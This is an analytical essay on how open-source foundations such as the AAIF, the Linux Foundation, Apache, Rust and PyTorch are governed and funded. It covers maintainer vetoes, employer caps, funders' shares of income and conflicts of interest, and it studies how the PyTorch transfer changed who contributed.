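| One ordinary Core Maintainer | Nothing alone | Nothing alone |
| Three ordinary Core Maintainers | Any amendment to the rules | Nothing alone |
| One Lead Maintainer | Any decision, if a Lead can act without the other | Nothing that the other Lead vetoes |
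| Both Lead Maintainers | Any decision or amendment | Most technical decisions; amendments if enough Core Maintainers and LF Projects agree |

The rules don't specify whether the Leads must use their veto jointly. If either can use it alone, an Anthropic employee can block any change to a protocol that Anthropic has given away. If they must act jointly, that employee needs Delimarsky's agreement to block a change.

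The Leads' power to remove Core Maintainers also weakens the two-thirds requirement, which is the Core Maintainers' main check on the Leads. If both Leads and two other Core Maintainers supported an amendment and the other four opposed it, it would fail with four votes out of eight. If the Leads then removed two of the opponents, it would have four votes out of six, which is exactly two-thirds. This would cause an uproar, LF Projects could refuse its approval, and nobody has suggested that either Lead would try it.

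There is a decent argument for this arrangement. A protocol needs to be coherent, and a committee of rivals may accept every member's favorite feature to keep the peace, whereas someone with final authority can refuse. MCP is also young and changes quickly, and Soria Parra helped invent it. Many users probably welcomed Anthropic's promise that the donation would not change the protocol's governance, but the promise also meant that Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer, kept all his authority.

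The rules describe MCP's hierarchy as similar to Python's, but Python abandoned the role of benevolent dictator years ago. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, gave it up in 2018 after a bitter argument over a small addition to the language's syntax. Python's developers replaced him with an elected council of five, and they thought carefully about employers' influence when they wrote its rules.

### Rules written to limit companies

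Python's constitution, PEP 13, lets no more than two of the five council members work for the same employer. If three people from one employer finish in the top five at an election, the one with the fewest votes loses the place to the next candidate. If a council member changes jobs between elections and becomes the third from one company, someone has to resign. The stated reason is that even the appearance of one company dominating Python could damage trust in it.

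Kubernetes has a similar rule. Its contributors elect a seven-member steering committee, and no employer may have more than a third of the seats, which means two at most. If MCP applied the same limit to its eight Core Maintainers, each company could also have at most two. Anthropic would already be at the limit, and a third maintainer from the company would have to step down.

Employer caps are clear, easy to apply and hard to evade without lying about where someone works. They make a project independent of any single company but no more independent of the industry. Python's cap, for example, would allow two people from Google, two from Microsoft and one from Amazon.

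The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, protects its developers more directly. Its board began in 2021 with five directors from the founding companies and five from the Rust project. A decision needs a majority of each group, so three of the original project directors could have blocked anything the companies wanted. The project's directors would keep this veto even if ten more companies bought seats, whereas on a board that voted as a single group, their share of the votes would fall from half to a quarter.

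A similar rule at the AAIF would give its maintainers a say over the budget that they don't currently have. But each side could block the other, so a dispute might leave the foundation unable to spend money, and maintainers couldn't use a veto to make companies pay for something they dislike. The Rust project's directors may also work for member companies, and they answer to the people who build Rust, a much larger group than its funders but a tiny fraction of the people who depend on software written in it.

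The Apache Software Foundation goes furthest in keeping companies out of its formal structure. Only individuals can be members, and they elect all nine directors. Companies can sponsor the foundation and get publicity in return, but sponsorship doesn't give them a board seat. Nalley was Apache's president for four years before he chaired the AAIF, so the AAIF's board has at least one person who knows that a foundation can work without selling board seats.

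Amazon may have influence over an Apache member it employs, but it has no right to dictate the member's vote and loses no formal power if the member ignores its wishes. This gives the member some room to resist. A company's representative on the AAIF board holds a seat that belongs to the company, which can presumably send someone more compliant next time.

### The seats that individuals lost in 2016

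The Linux Foundation once let individuals elect part of its board. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, described the arrangement in a blog post in January 2016, just after it ended. The foundation's largest corporate members chose ten directors, the middle tier chose three and the smallest companies chose one. Individuals who paid $99 a year elected two. The board then amended the bylaws to end individuals' right to elect directors. The new bylaws still allowed directors from the wider community but did not require any.

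Garrett pointed out that the change came a few months after Karen Sandler announced she would stand for one of the seats. Sandler ran the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that was funding a lawsuit accusing VMware, a Linux Foundation member, of breaking the Linux kernel's licence. Some companies might therefore have preferred not to have her on the board, but the timing alone doesn't prove that this was the board's reason for the change.

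Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, replied that the same people remained on the board and that the balance between corporate and community directors had not changed. He said the foundation now recruited community directors the same way other leading organisations did.

Both accounts can be true. The individuals' directors had two votes against the companies' fourteen, so removing the elections can't have changed the result of many votes. It did change who could choose a community director. Before 2016, a few thousand supporters could elect somebody whom every corporate member disliked, and that person would see the board's papers, ask questions and put objections on the record. Afterwards, a critic could join the board only with its approval.

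The episode shows the risk of relying on small guarantees of public representation. The companies' directors had enough votes to remove the individuals' seats, and did so at about the time those seats might have become awkward. The Rust Foundation's double majority would be much harder to abolish this way, provided it also applies to changes in the voting rules. The public membership terms show no comparable protection for the Gates Foundation's seat at the AAIF.

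### Money for the board, code for the maintainers

People who defend corporate boards reasonably argue that it doesn't much matter that companies buy the board seats, because the board controls only the money, while maintainers control the code. The PyTorch Foundation adopted this split when Meta gave PyTorch away in 2022. AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia took seats on its board, and PyTorch's maintainers, who hold their positions as individuals, kept control of technical decisions. The charter of FINOS (2024), a Linux Foundation fund for software used in finance, has the same division.

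On paper, the split at the AAIF is strict. MCP's rules give the AAIF's board no vote on the specification or on amendments to the rules. Even if all ten directors agreed that MCP should have elected leaders, they would have to persuade a current Lead Maintainer to propose the change. A Platinum company that wants a new feature has to submit a written proposal like anyone else, and even the Lead Maintainers are supposed to use the same process as outsiders when they change the code. These rules are a convincing defence against the charge that $350,000 buys a feature.

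Separating budgets from code works less well as a defence against the broader charge that the same companies run both. Cooper sits on the AAIF's board for OpenAI and is also a Core Maintainer of MCP. Anthropic has a director on the board, the chair of the technical committee and at least two of MCP's Core Maintainers. These people may be careful to keep their roles separate, but the split was supposed to put budgets and code in different hands, and it has only partly done so.

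Choosing which projects to admit requires technical judgement, but the AAIF assigns that decision to representatives of the companies that pay the highest dues. Admitted projects receive the foundation's name and publicity. Spending also affects code, even when nobody discusses specific features. For example, if a board funded security tests for MCP but not for goose, it would make MCP safer to use. Maintainers' salaries also influence the code, and they mostly come from employers rather than the foundation.

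Nalley's best example of the system working is MCP Apps, an extension released in January 2026 that lets a tool display charts and forms inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it with a community project called MCP-UI, and ChatGPT and Claude both support it. Nalley credited MCP's move to neutral governance with making the collaboration possible. That can't be the whole explanation, because the companies published their joint proposal in November 2025, a few weeks before the AAIF existed. Perhaps they already expected the move, or didn't need a foundation to start solving a problem they shared as rivals.

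It is also hard to tell from the written rules what happens in the meetings. Under the 2021 charter of LF Edge, another Linux Foundation fund, board meetings are private unless the board decides otherwise, and invited guests can't vote. MCP's maintainers must record their decisions and the discussions behind them where others can read them. As a result, an outsider can often follow an argument about a data format more easily than one about a budget. The AAIF has promised to be transparent about budgets in 2027.

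Even with full minutes, readers would have to guess at the hardest part, which is how the veto and employers' interests affect decisions. If a Lead Maintainer never uses the veto, it may be because the Core Maintainers make good decisions, or because they don't propose changes he would reject. Under the rules, Cooper votes on changes to MCP as an individual and OpenAI has no seat, but we can't tell from this how he would vote if the right decision for MCP were bad for ChatGPT.

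## Who pays, and what the accounts show

Membership dues and donations bring the Linux Foundation more money than anything else, but they make up less than half of its income. The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives these figures for 2025, which were forecasts rather than final accounts:

| Income | Amount |
|---|---|
| Membership and donations | $133.3 million |
| Project services | $83.6 million |
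| Event sponsorship and registration | $58.6 million |
| Training and certification | $29.6 million |
| Other | $6.2 million |
| Total | $311.3 million |

The foundation expected to spend $284.8 million, nearly two thirds of it on support for particular projects. Only $8.4 million, or 3 percent, was for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Employers pay most kernel developers directly, so the small share is not a sign of neglect. A single release in 2025 had 2,057 contributors.

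The Linux Foundation pays Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, so his salary doesn't come from a company that sells Linux products. Siviq's *The Linux Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's 2024 tax return, lists his total pay as $1.6 million. By contrast, Anthropic employs one of the two people who can veto changes to MCP.

### Two totals for the same year

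The Linux Foundation's revenue is surprisingly hard to determine. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2024) forecast revenue of $292.2 million for 2024, but ProPublica's *The Linux Foundation*, a page that collects the foundation's tax returns, gives $220.7 million. The spending figures differ even more, at $299.7 million in the report and $204.4 million on ProPublica's page. The report therefore forecast a deficit of $7.5 million, while ProPublica's page shows a surplus of $16.4 million.

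Bad forecasting may explain part of the difference, but missing by a quarter would be remarkable so late in the year. The two documents may also cover different organisations. ProPublica's copy of the foundation's 2021 return lists several related bodies, including LF Charities and Linux Foundation Europe, whose income wouldn't normally appear on the parent's return. Adding their income to the parent's wouldn't give a reliable total, because money moves within the group. Grantable's *The Linux Foundation*, another summary of tax data, shows LF Charities giving the parent $6.8 million across 2023 and 2024. The annual report's "gross revenue" could also include money that the foundation collects and passes on. The published figures don't explain the $71.5 million difference.

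The income categories are also hard to compare. On the 2021 tax return, membership dues were $19.1 million out of $140 million, or 14 percent, while "project and event fees" were $89.1 million. In the 2025 annual report, membership and donations are 43 percent. The difference is probably because dues for individual funds such as the AAIF count as project fees in one document and as membership in the other, not because the foundation tripled its reliance on members in four years. Neither percentage includes everything members pay, since the same companies sponsor conferences and send their staff on courses.

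Tax law also affects who gives. The Linux Foundation is a business league, so donors can't deduct gifts to it as charitable contributions, as they could with gifts to a charity such as the Apache Software Foundation. This gives individuals who want to support open source a reason to give elsewhere, but companies can usually deduct their dues as a business expense.

### Measuring dependence

Three numbers give a reasonable picture of how much a foundation depends on its funders: the largest funder's share of income, the five largest funders' share, and the number of months the foundation could continue if those five left. The number of months is the foundation's reserves divided by its monthly shortfall, which is its monthly spending minus the monthly income that would remain.

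The Linux Foundation names its members but not what each of them pays in total, and the public version of a US non-profit's tax return doesn't have to identify donors. The best available figure is from 2020, before AI companies became such important members. According to the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), no member provided more than 2 percent of that year's "financial sponsorship". If that term covers most of the foundation's income, the five largest funders together provided at most 10 percent.

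At the end of 2024 the foundation had net assets of $144.6 million and was spending about $17 million a month, so its reserves would have lasted eight and a half months with no income. If it had lost only membership dues and donations, and these were 43 percent of its income as in the 2025 forecast, the reserves would have lasted about 22 months without any spending cuts. If members walked out, the reserves would probably last somewhere between the two, because a company that stops paying dues is unlikely to keep sponsoring conferences.

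When the pandemic stopped most conferences in 2020, the foundation's revenue fell from $124.5 million to $106.4 million. It cut spending by almost as much and ended the year with a surplus of $10.9 million. A similar loss in members' dues would be harder to absorb, because the foundation saved the cost of holding the cancelled conferences but would still have to pay to run its projects.

Apache is a better example because its largest recent gift is public. Anthropic gave it $1.5 million for a new programme on AI. The Apache Software Foundation's *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026) shows total revenue of $3.87 million for the year, so the gift was equal to 39 percent of revenue. The accounts don't list the gift separately, but public donations rose from $112,000 to $1.75 million, so most or all of it must be in that year's income. These figures may not be final, since the foundation's *Board minutes*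 (2026) for June include a treasurer's report that an audit was just starting.

| Measure | Linux Foundation | Apache |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funder's share | At most 2 percent (2020) | 39 percent (2025–26) |
| Five largest funders' share | At most 10 percent (2020) | At least 39 percent |
| Time covered if all income stops | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Time covered if the main corporate income stops | 22 months, without membership and donations | 27 months, without Anthropic and all sponsors |

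Apache could last longer without its funders, even though it looks far more dependent on them by the first two measures. Without Anthropic's gift, it would have had an operating deficit of about $136,000, less than the previous year's. Its $5 million in net assets could cover a deficit of that size for more than 30 years.

Apache could do without Anthropic's money because it hasn't yet built its budget around it. If it used the gift to hire five engineers, it would have to find their salaries elsewhere or dismiss them when the money ran out, and Anthropic's opinion would matter more. The AI programme has a target of $10 million over several years. If AI companies provide most of that and Apache spends it on permanent staff, its accounts will look healthier, but it will depend more on those companies.

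Several foundations can depend on the same company. Anthropic, for example, pays dues to the AAIF and has given Apache and the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million each. An AI company in financial trouble could cut all such payments at once, but each foundation's accounts show only its own exposure.

### What the money comes with

Apache's board answers to its 1,188 individual members rather than its sponsors, though a sponsor can still threaten to leave. The foundation also takes no government money. This arrangement keeps its budget small. Apache has hundreds of projects and spends about $2.5 million a year, roughly what the Linux Foundation spends in four or five days.

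Mozilla has much more money, but its reliance on one company is a much bigger problem. Google pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's browser, Firefox, whose main competitor is Google's Chrome. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified in May 2025 that Firefox produced about 90 percent of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85 percent of this came from Google. Google therefore provided roughly three quarters of Mozilla's total revenue.

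Muhlheim was testifying in an antitrust case in which the US government wanted to ban such payments. Mozilla has opposed Google on plenty of technical questions despite taking its money. But here Mozilla was arguing that its largest competitor should be allowed to keep paying it, because losing the payments could put Firefox out of business. Their interests coincided without Google having a seat on Mozilla's board. In September 2025 the judge allowed the payments to continue, but without exclusivity. A fall in Mozilla's revenue had already affected shared software in 2020, when it laid off about 250 people, including many who worked on Rust.

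The Python Software Foundation (PSF) supports the Python language and runs the registry from which programmers download Python packages. In October 2025 it withdrew its application for a $1.5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation for security work. The grant's terms barred the PSF from running programmes that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. The terms applied to all the PSF's activities, including those the grant wouldn't pay for, and the government could have demanded back money the PSF had already spent.

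The grant would have provided about 15 percent of the PSF's annual budget of roughly $5 million in each of its two years. Turning it down took some courage, but it was easier than giving up money that already paid people's salaries, so we can't infer from it what the PSF would do if a long-standing sponsor made a similar demand.

In January 2026 Anthropic promised the PSF $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security. This matched the amount and duration of the government funding whose conditions the PSF had avoided, but it made the PSF more reliant on an AI company. That may well be a good trade, since Anthropic depends on Python and wants it to be secure. But Anthropic will have more influence over the PSF when the two years end than it has now, particularly if the PSF has come to rely on the work the gift pays for.

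The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, comes closest to having no funder it needs to please. Its revenue in 2023–24 was about $185 million, most of it from some eight million donors whose average gift was around $11. No donor of that size can influence the foundation by threatening to stop giving. But Wikipedia can ask for money on a website that hundreds of millions of people visit. Most people who rely on PyTorch or MCP have never seen either project's website, so an appeal there would reach very few of them.

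Smaller projects can raise money from many sources through a shared organisation that handles it for them. In 2024, 33,187 sponsors supported projects through Open Source Collective, which paid maintainers $9.7 million, according to its *2024/25 Board Report and Strategic Update* (2025). It also publishes every payment it receives or makes, so anyone can calculate how much a project depends on its largest sponsor. The Linux Foundation could publish the same information for its members, although some would probably object.

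Public money is the other obvious alternative. In 2022 Germany set up what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency to pay for the maintenance of widely used open-source software. It gave the GNOME desktop project €1 million in 2023. The agency generally pays for agreed pieces of work, which protects taxpayers but also gives the state some say over what maintainers do next. The money also depends on the German budget, so a new government could cut it for reasons unrelated to software.

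Governments can also shape a project before a foundation hosts it. The US Defense Department's FutureG office chose two companies, DeepSig and SRS, to lead development of the first version of open software for 5G and 6G mobile networks. The Linux Foundation expects to become the software's neutral host later.

Public funding, unlike any of the corporate models, makes a foundation less dependent on industry. It works best as one source among several, because a foundation that got three quarters of its money from the German government would depend on that government much as Mozilla depends on Google.

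### Support that accounts leave out

Cash is a small part of what companies give to open source. A survey by the Linux Foundation, GitHub and Harvard researchers (Linux Foundation, 2024) led to an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year in total, of which 86 percent is the working time of employees and contractors. The total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from the organisations that answered, but it is plausible that labour makes up most of the support.

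A rough calculation for the Linux Foundation supports the same conclusion. The foundation counted 100,182 developers contributing to its projects in 2025. If they averaged one hour a week, valued at $100 an hour, their work would be worth about $520 million a year, far more than the foundation's revenue. Employers don't pay for all of this work, because some developers contribute unpaid in the evenings and at weekends. But a company that employs 50 maintainers of a project can do more damage by reassigning them than by cancelling its membership, and the foundation's accounts would barely show its departure.

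Sourceware, which hosts GCC, is an extreme case. GCC is a compiler, a program that turns source code into working programs, and much of the world's software depends on it. In its latest financial year, Sourceware spent $6,359, of which $6,195 was for a new server, leaving about $164 for everything else. It can spend so little because it receives much of what it needs in kind. A single modest donor could therefore cover its cash spending but not replace all its supporters.

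Cloud credits are easier to value, but they are harder to replace than they look. In 2018 Google promised $9 million in credits to the Linux Foundation body that hosts Kubernetes, to pay for testing the software and distributing it to users. Unlike cash, the credits can be spent only with Google, and moving the tests to another supplier later takes months of engineering work. This puts the foundation in the chipmaker's position in the hold-up problem described earlier.

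Free AI tools may create a similar dependence. Apache's new programme includes access to AI models and tools for its projects. These can be very useful to a volunteer with hundreds of bug reports to read. Providing them costs the AI company much less than the list price, so any value in the accounts would be somewhat arbitrary. If maintainers come to need a particular model to keep up with their work, its maker will have influence over the project that doesn't appear on any membership list.

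Changes in bookkeeping can also mislead readers. Apache's reported spending on infrastructure fell from $1.46 million to $109,000 in a year, almost certainly because Apache moved its engineers' pay to a new line for staffing. That line appeared in the same accounts at $1.58 million.

### Directors with two loyalties

Directors have a duty to act for the foundation rather than for their employers, and foundations usually put this into practice through a conflict-of-interest policy. The Linux Foundation has one, but it reported on its 2021 and 2024 tax returns that it doesn't require directors to disclose potential conflicts every year. On the 2021 return, it also answered "no" to whether it regularly monitored and enforced the policy.

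By 2024 it had a procedure for handling conflicts. The board reviews the policy once a year, and outside lawyers examine any reported conflict and can refer it to the board. This is better than nothing, but it relies on people to report themselves or their colleagues.

In its *Code of Ethics*, the Linux Foundation (2025) tells employees, contractors, volunteers and anyone acting on its behalf to report interests that might compromise their judgement or the foundation's neutrality. The code doesn't mention directors, but they may count as volunteers, since the 2024 return lists 20 volunteers and 20 directors the foundation doesn't pay. The code explicitly excludes people who contribute to projects without working for the foundation, so it wouldn't cover a maintainer at Microsoft who approved a change mainly because it helped Microsoft.

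Other foundations' conflict-of-interest rules vary in whom they cover. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that hosts open-source projects, applies its rules to directors, staff and members of the committees that lead its projects. Under the OpenInfra Foundation's *Appendix 5*, people who notice a conflict should ask the executive director for guidance. That could be awkward if the conflict involves one of the directors the executive director reports to.

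These policies are mostly meant to stop people from enriching themselves. The Conservancy's policy covers transactions that might privately benefit a director or staff member, and the .NET Foundation's *Bylaws* have a clause on contracts between the foundation and its own directors. Although the bylaws set special rules for those contracts, they treat a company's representative on the board as normal and let the founding member appoint a director.

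The Linux Foundation's 2024 tax return lists 20 of its 21 voting directors as independent. Under the tax rules, that mainly depends on whether they or their relatives get money from the foundation. A director can easily meet that test even if Microsoft appoints, employs and can replace them, though most people wouldn't call such a director independent.

Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would help when only one company has a conflict. If Google offered to sell the foundation server time, Google's director could leave the room while the others voted. But suppose the AAIF's board had to decide whether to fund a standard for tracing harm caused by AI agents, and every top-tier member expected the standard to cost it money. Excluding every director with a conflict would then leave almost no one to vote.

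### Do rival funders cancel one another out?

Defenders of foundations can answer that no single company pays enough to sway a foundation's decisions and that the companies compete fiercely with each other. Intel's director, for example, would not let the foundation favor Qualcomm's chips. They argue that because its more than 2,000 members want different things, the foundation is free to do what is best for the projects.

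As on the AAIF's board, rivalry helps only where the funders disagree, and a little statistics shows how quickly the argument breaks down when they don't. Suppose *n* funders pay equal amounts, and the correlation between any two funders' interests on some question is *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one funder's interest tells you nothing about another's, and 1 means that they all want the same thing. The group then provides as much balance as this number of unrelated funders:

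*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Survey researchers use the same formula to work out how much they learn from interviewing people who live near one another and tend to have similar opinions.

| Correlation between funders' interests | 20 funders are worth | 2,126 funders are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2,126 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

The Linux Foundation had 2,126 members in 2025. If their interests were uncorrelated, they would balance one another extremely well. At a correlation of only 0.1, they would balance one another only as well as ten independent funders, and at 0.5, only as well as two. Adding another thousand companies would make almost no difference at either correlation. Nobody has measured these correlations, and they must vary from one question to the next. They may be close to zero on whose chips PyTorch should support first. Companies that sell agents probably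 have highly correlated interests on whether AI developers should be liable for what their agents do.

Members broadly agree on several of the foundation's own activities. It helps defend members against companies that buy patents to sue over them. In 2025 its board set up a committee on policy, security and AI to coordinate responses to common problems, and it worked with Hugging Face, Mozilla and others on guidance for applying the EU's AI Act. Much of this work may also be good for the public, but it is collective action by an industry, and disagreements among members don't restrain it.

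Competition lawyers worry that rivals who meet may make agreements that harm their customers. The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Policy* reflects this concern. It sets rules for holding meetings and writing standards, and it forbids rejecting an applicant for an anti-competitive purpose.

Customers could provide some of the missing balance. The foundation's members include Bank of America, Coca-Cola and the LEGO Group, which buy far more AI than they sell and would benefit from cheaper, safer products. Customers can be effective when they have an organisation of their own. In 2025, large financial institutions in the Linux Foundation's fund for financial software forked a program for managing business processes and developed it under shared control.

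Organizations outside the technology industry have much less weight than technology companies on the Linux Foundation's board. The foundation's 2025 annual report lists 23 directors and names a company for 18 of them. All 18 come from businesses that make technology, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Samsung, and none comes from a bank, a retailer or a hospital.

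## Why companies give AI projects away, and what changed afterwards

Companies that give AI software to a foundation mostly hope that other companies will help write it. After Meta gave PyTorch away in 2022, nearly all the extra help came from chipmakers. Meta's employees probably still write most of the code. Companies support these projects mainly with their engineers' time, so the share of code a company writes is a better guide to how much a foundation depends on that company than the foundation's list of members.

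### What donors hope to gain

In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2024) studied 43 AI projects that companies and a few other organisations donated to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022. All but PyTorch went to LF AI & Data, the foundation's branch for AI and data software. Osborne read the donors' pitches to the foundation and the announcements that followed, sent maintainers a questionnaire, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

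The maintainers of 16 projects answered the questionnaire. This is how many called each motive important:

| Motive | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Attracting new contributors | 100% |
| Increasing adoption | 88% |
| Using the foundation's support services | 87% |
| Moving to open governance | 81% |
| Building the company's reputation | 75% |
| Speeding up development | 69% |
| Influencing industry standards | 63% |

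Each of the 16 replies accounts for about six percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little. Respondents could also rate every motive as important, which makes it hard to tell what would have changed their minds.

Most donors wanted open governance mainly for the other benefits they expected it to bring. A maintainer of ONNX-MLIR, a compiler for AI models, expected to keep doing the same work while benefiting from "a community helping us achieve our own goals". A maintainer of Ludwig, a toolkit for building AI models, said companies prefer not to contribute to a project started by a possible competitor. Donating the project can reassure them, which is the hold-up argument from the donor's side.

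Customers can want the same reassurance. Kedro, a tool for organising data-science code, came from a consultancy whose clients worried that nobody would maintain it if the consultancy's team disappeared. This gave the consultancy a commercial reason to make Kedro less dependent on itself. One of Kedro's maintainers suspected that senior managers would never have agreed to publish the code without pressure from clients.

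Some donations start with employees rather than corporate strategists. Managers made the decision to donate at 44 percent of the projects that replied, and developers drove it at 38 percent. Ludwig's maintainer called the project his "baby" and donated it so that it would survive after he left the company. After Kedro was donated, its developers could use Slack and Discord, which their employer had banned or made difficult to get approved.

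Several maintainers doubted that a donation would change much by itself. One who worked on Elyra, a set of tools for building AI workflows, said the original inventors still drove every project he had seen, with feedback from a few more people. A Kedro maintainer had rejected outside contributions because they weren't good enough, and Ludwig's maintainer said turning outsiders into useful contributors took time and money.

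Osborne was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time, although a British research council paid for the study. He told interviewees that the work was independent, but people may still be reluctant to criticise a foundation to which they have just given a project. The study also leaves out companies that considered donating a project but kept it. It is good evidence of the range of motives but much weaker on how common each one is.

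Nobody from PyTorch answered the questionnaire, so what the other maintainers said about Meta's motives is speculation. One from Kedro thought that Meta had moved PyTorch to a foundation "to destroy TensorFlow", Google's competing framework, which didn't have open governance. Another Kedro maintainer suggested that Google would struggle to compete with the alliance of large companies on the PyTorch Foundation's board, but Google itself joined that alliance.

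Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) gave a more idealistic reason, promising that a diverse board would make decisions openly for many years. Yue and Nagle describe a more practical aim of attracting code and money from other organisations. They suspect that Meta wanted control while it was unclear how anyone would profit from AI, and gave it up once outside help seemed more valuable. This is plausible, but they could not test it.

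### Comparing PyTorch before and after

Yue and Nagle collected the public record of contributions to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023. It covers 4,138 people, about a third of them from Meta. For each month, they recorded whether each person had made at least one commit, which is a saved set of changes to the code.

Comparing activity before and after the transfer would be misleading, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after Meta's announcement and interest in AI exploded. Yue and Nagle used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another group that lived through the same events. Here are the averages implied by their results for people at outside companies:

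| Employer | Active in an average month before April 2022 | Active in an average month from October 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 9.9% | 20.1% | +10.2 points |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 10.7% | −1.3 points |

If nothing had happened to chipmakers in particular, we would expect their participation to have fallen by about 1.3 points too. It rose by 10.2 points instead, so the estimated effect is the difference, 11.5 points. Yue and Nagle report the increase in chipmakers' participation as 47 percent, but the averages in their results imply that it roughly doubled.

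This reasoning assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the transfer. They had done so beforehand, which supports the assumption, but ChatGPT might have excited chipmakers more than companies that write applications. To check this, Yue and Nagle made the same comparison for TensorFlow, which Google controlled throughout, and found that the gap between chipmakers and other companies hardly changed. Subtracting TensorFlow's small change from PyTorch's left an effect of 9.8 points, so a general rush into AI is unlikely to explain it.

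The result fits the prediction that a transfer matters most to firms that must adapt their products to the software. Google counts as a chipmaker here because nearly all its contributions helped PyTorch run on Google's own AI chips. Cloud providers and application developers didn't contribute more, even though Amazon and Microsoft had joined PyTorch's first board.

There is still reason to be cautious about the size of the effect. Chipmakers' participation had already gained 8 points relative to other companies' between April and September 2022, before the public knew about the transfer. Yue and Nagle attribute this to Meta and the Linux Foundation privately telling some companies about the plan. But they don't know which companies, and most of the increase came from chipmakers without a seat on the first board. One of them, Apple, announced in May 2022 that PyTorch could train models on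 the graphics processors in its Macs. Apple may have known about the transfer, or its software may simply have been ready.

The TensorFlow comparison also can't rule out causes that affected only PyTorch. PyTorch 2.0, released in March 2023, was partly meant to make new chips easier to support, so it would probably have attracted chipmakers whoever owned the project.

The Linux Foundation took technical control of only PyTorch's main code repository, but the study covers more than 70 repositories. In the main repository alone, the estimated effect is about a third smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual threshold. Yue and Nagle reasonably reply that outsiders probably thought the whole family of projects had moved. The transfer probably did encourage chipmakers, but one event with this many complications can't show precisely how much.

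Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, although neither had a role in the study's design or conclusions. The Linux Foundation would presumably like to tell companies that chipmakers invest more in projects it hosts, but the study's other main finding, that the transfer did little to increase PyTorch's total activity, is less favorable to it.

### A small shift in a lopsided project

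The results for all outside companies together are less dramatic. These are the shares of each group that were active in an average month:

| Affiliation | April 2020 to March 2022 | April to September 2022 | October 2022 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle put the outside companies' increase at about 25 percent, but they divided by the later figure. Measured from the starting level, the increase is about 35 percent. The increase in the year after the transfer was too noisy to be statistically significant when compared with people who had no known company.

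Meta's participation rose during the transition, then dropped sharply to about its earlier average. Several of its more experienced contributors made their last commits just before the announcement. The transfer may have given Meta less reason to invest, as economic theory predicts, but Meta also announced more than 11,000 layoffs in November 2022. Yue and Nagle don't claim to know how much of the drop the transfer caused, since Meta chose when to transfer the project.

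In total, these averages imply that about 311 people were active in a typical month before April 2022, 399 during the transition, and 354 after the transfer. Yue and Nagle call the lasting gain very small, and some of it may just be PyTorch's earlier growth continuing.

The change looks even smaller next to Meta's share of the work. Meta's employees made more than 70 percent of all commits, while Yue and Nagle attribute 7.19 percent to the 72 outside companies they studied. A 25 percent rise in those companies' commits would have brought their share to only about 9 percent. This is a rough illustration because the 25 percent measures how likely people were to be active, not how much code they wrote.

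The 7.19 percent may also be too low. Yue and Nagle's list of the largest contributors shows about 14,700 commits to PyTorch from 24 outside companies and 52,851 from Meta, which suggests an outside share of nearly 20 percent. A 25 percent increase would raise that share to about a quarter. Meta would still contribute close to three times as much as all the other companies combined, and more if the 7.19 percent figure is right.

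Some of the outside code wasn't independent of Meta. A quarter of those 14,700 commits came from Quansight, a consultancy. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* that Meta had hired Quansight to work on PyTorch. Someone on the Quansight side told them that an observer would think the two companies' developers were "all one big team". Counting commits by employer therefore understates how much of the work Meta paid for.

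Osborne and colleagues put Meta's share of commits up to the transfer at 84 percent. Their figure is higher than Yue and Nagle's partly because they looked at a different period and set of repositories. Their interviews help explain why chipmakers might have cared who was in charge. Chipmakers regularly met Meta's maintainers in private to discuss upcoming releases and what each side planned to contribute. Before the transfer, a company with a complaint about a rival had to take it to Meta. One contributor recalled that when a bug from AMD slowed his team down, his team would ask Meta to confine AMD to its own part of the code.

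### Taking part without taking control

PyTorch got some of what donors say they want. It gained contributors, but these were mostly chipmakers with a direct interest in making their own products work. The example gives companies little reason to expect that donating a project will lead its users to start fixing bugs. It also doesn't show that a donation speeds up development, since total activity changed so little.

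It is harder to judge whether the transfer increased adoption or helped PyTorch become an industry standard, because PyTorch was already extremely popular. Yue and Nagle cite a count in which almost 70 percent of machine-learning papers with published code used it. Mark Zuckerberg has told Meta's shareholders that this popularity is valuable because the company can easily use outside research built on PyTorch. Meta does not have to control the foundation to keep that benefit.

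Better rules can also attract contributors without any company giving a project away. *Governance Matters* (Oliveira, Amoakohene and colleagues, 2026) studied data.table, a project that had relied on one core maintainer and built up a large backlog. After the project reformed its governance, recruitment of new contributors tripled, and the time needed to deal with a proposed change fell from more than 700 days to less than a week. The study covers only one project and has no comparison group, but it suggests that donors who want more contributors could start by responding promptly to the contributors they already have.

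None of these measures of participation shows that a project is independent. If Intel assigned 20 more engineers to make PyTorch fast on Intel chips, PyTorch would improve and depend a little less on Meta, but a little more on Intel. Neither the engineers nor their code would help the foundation refuse something that both companies want.

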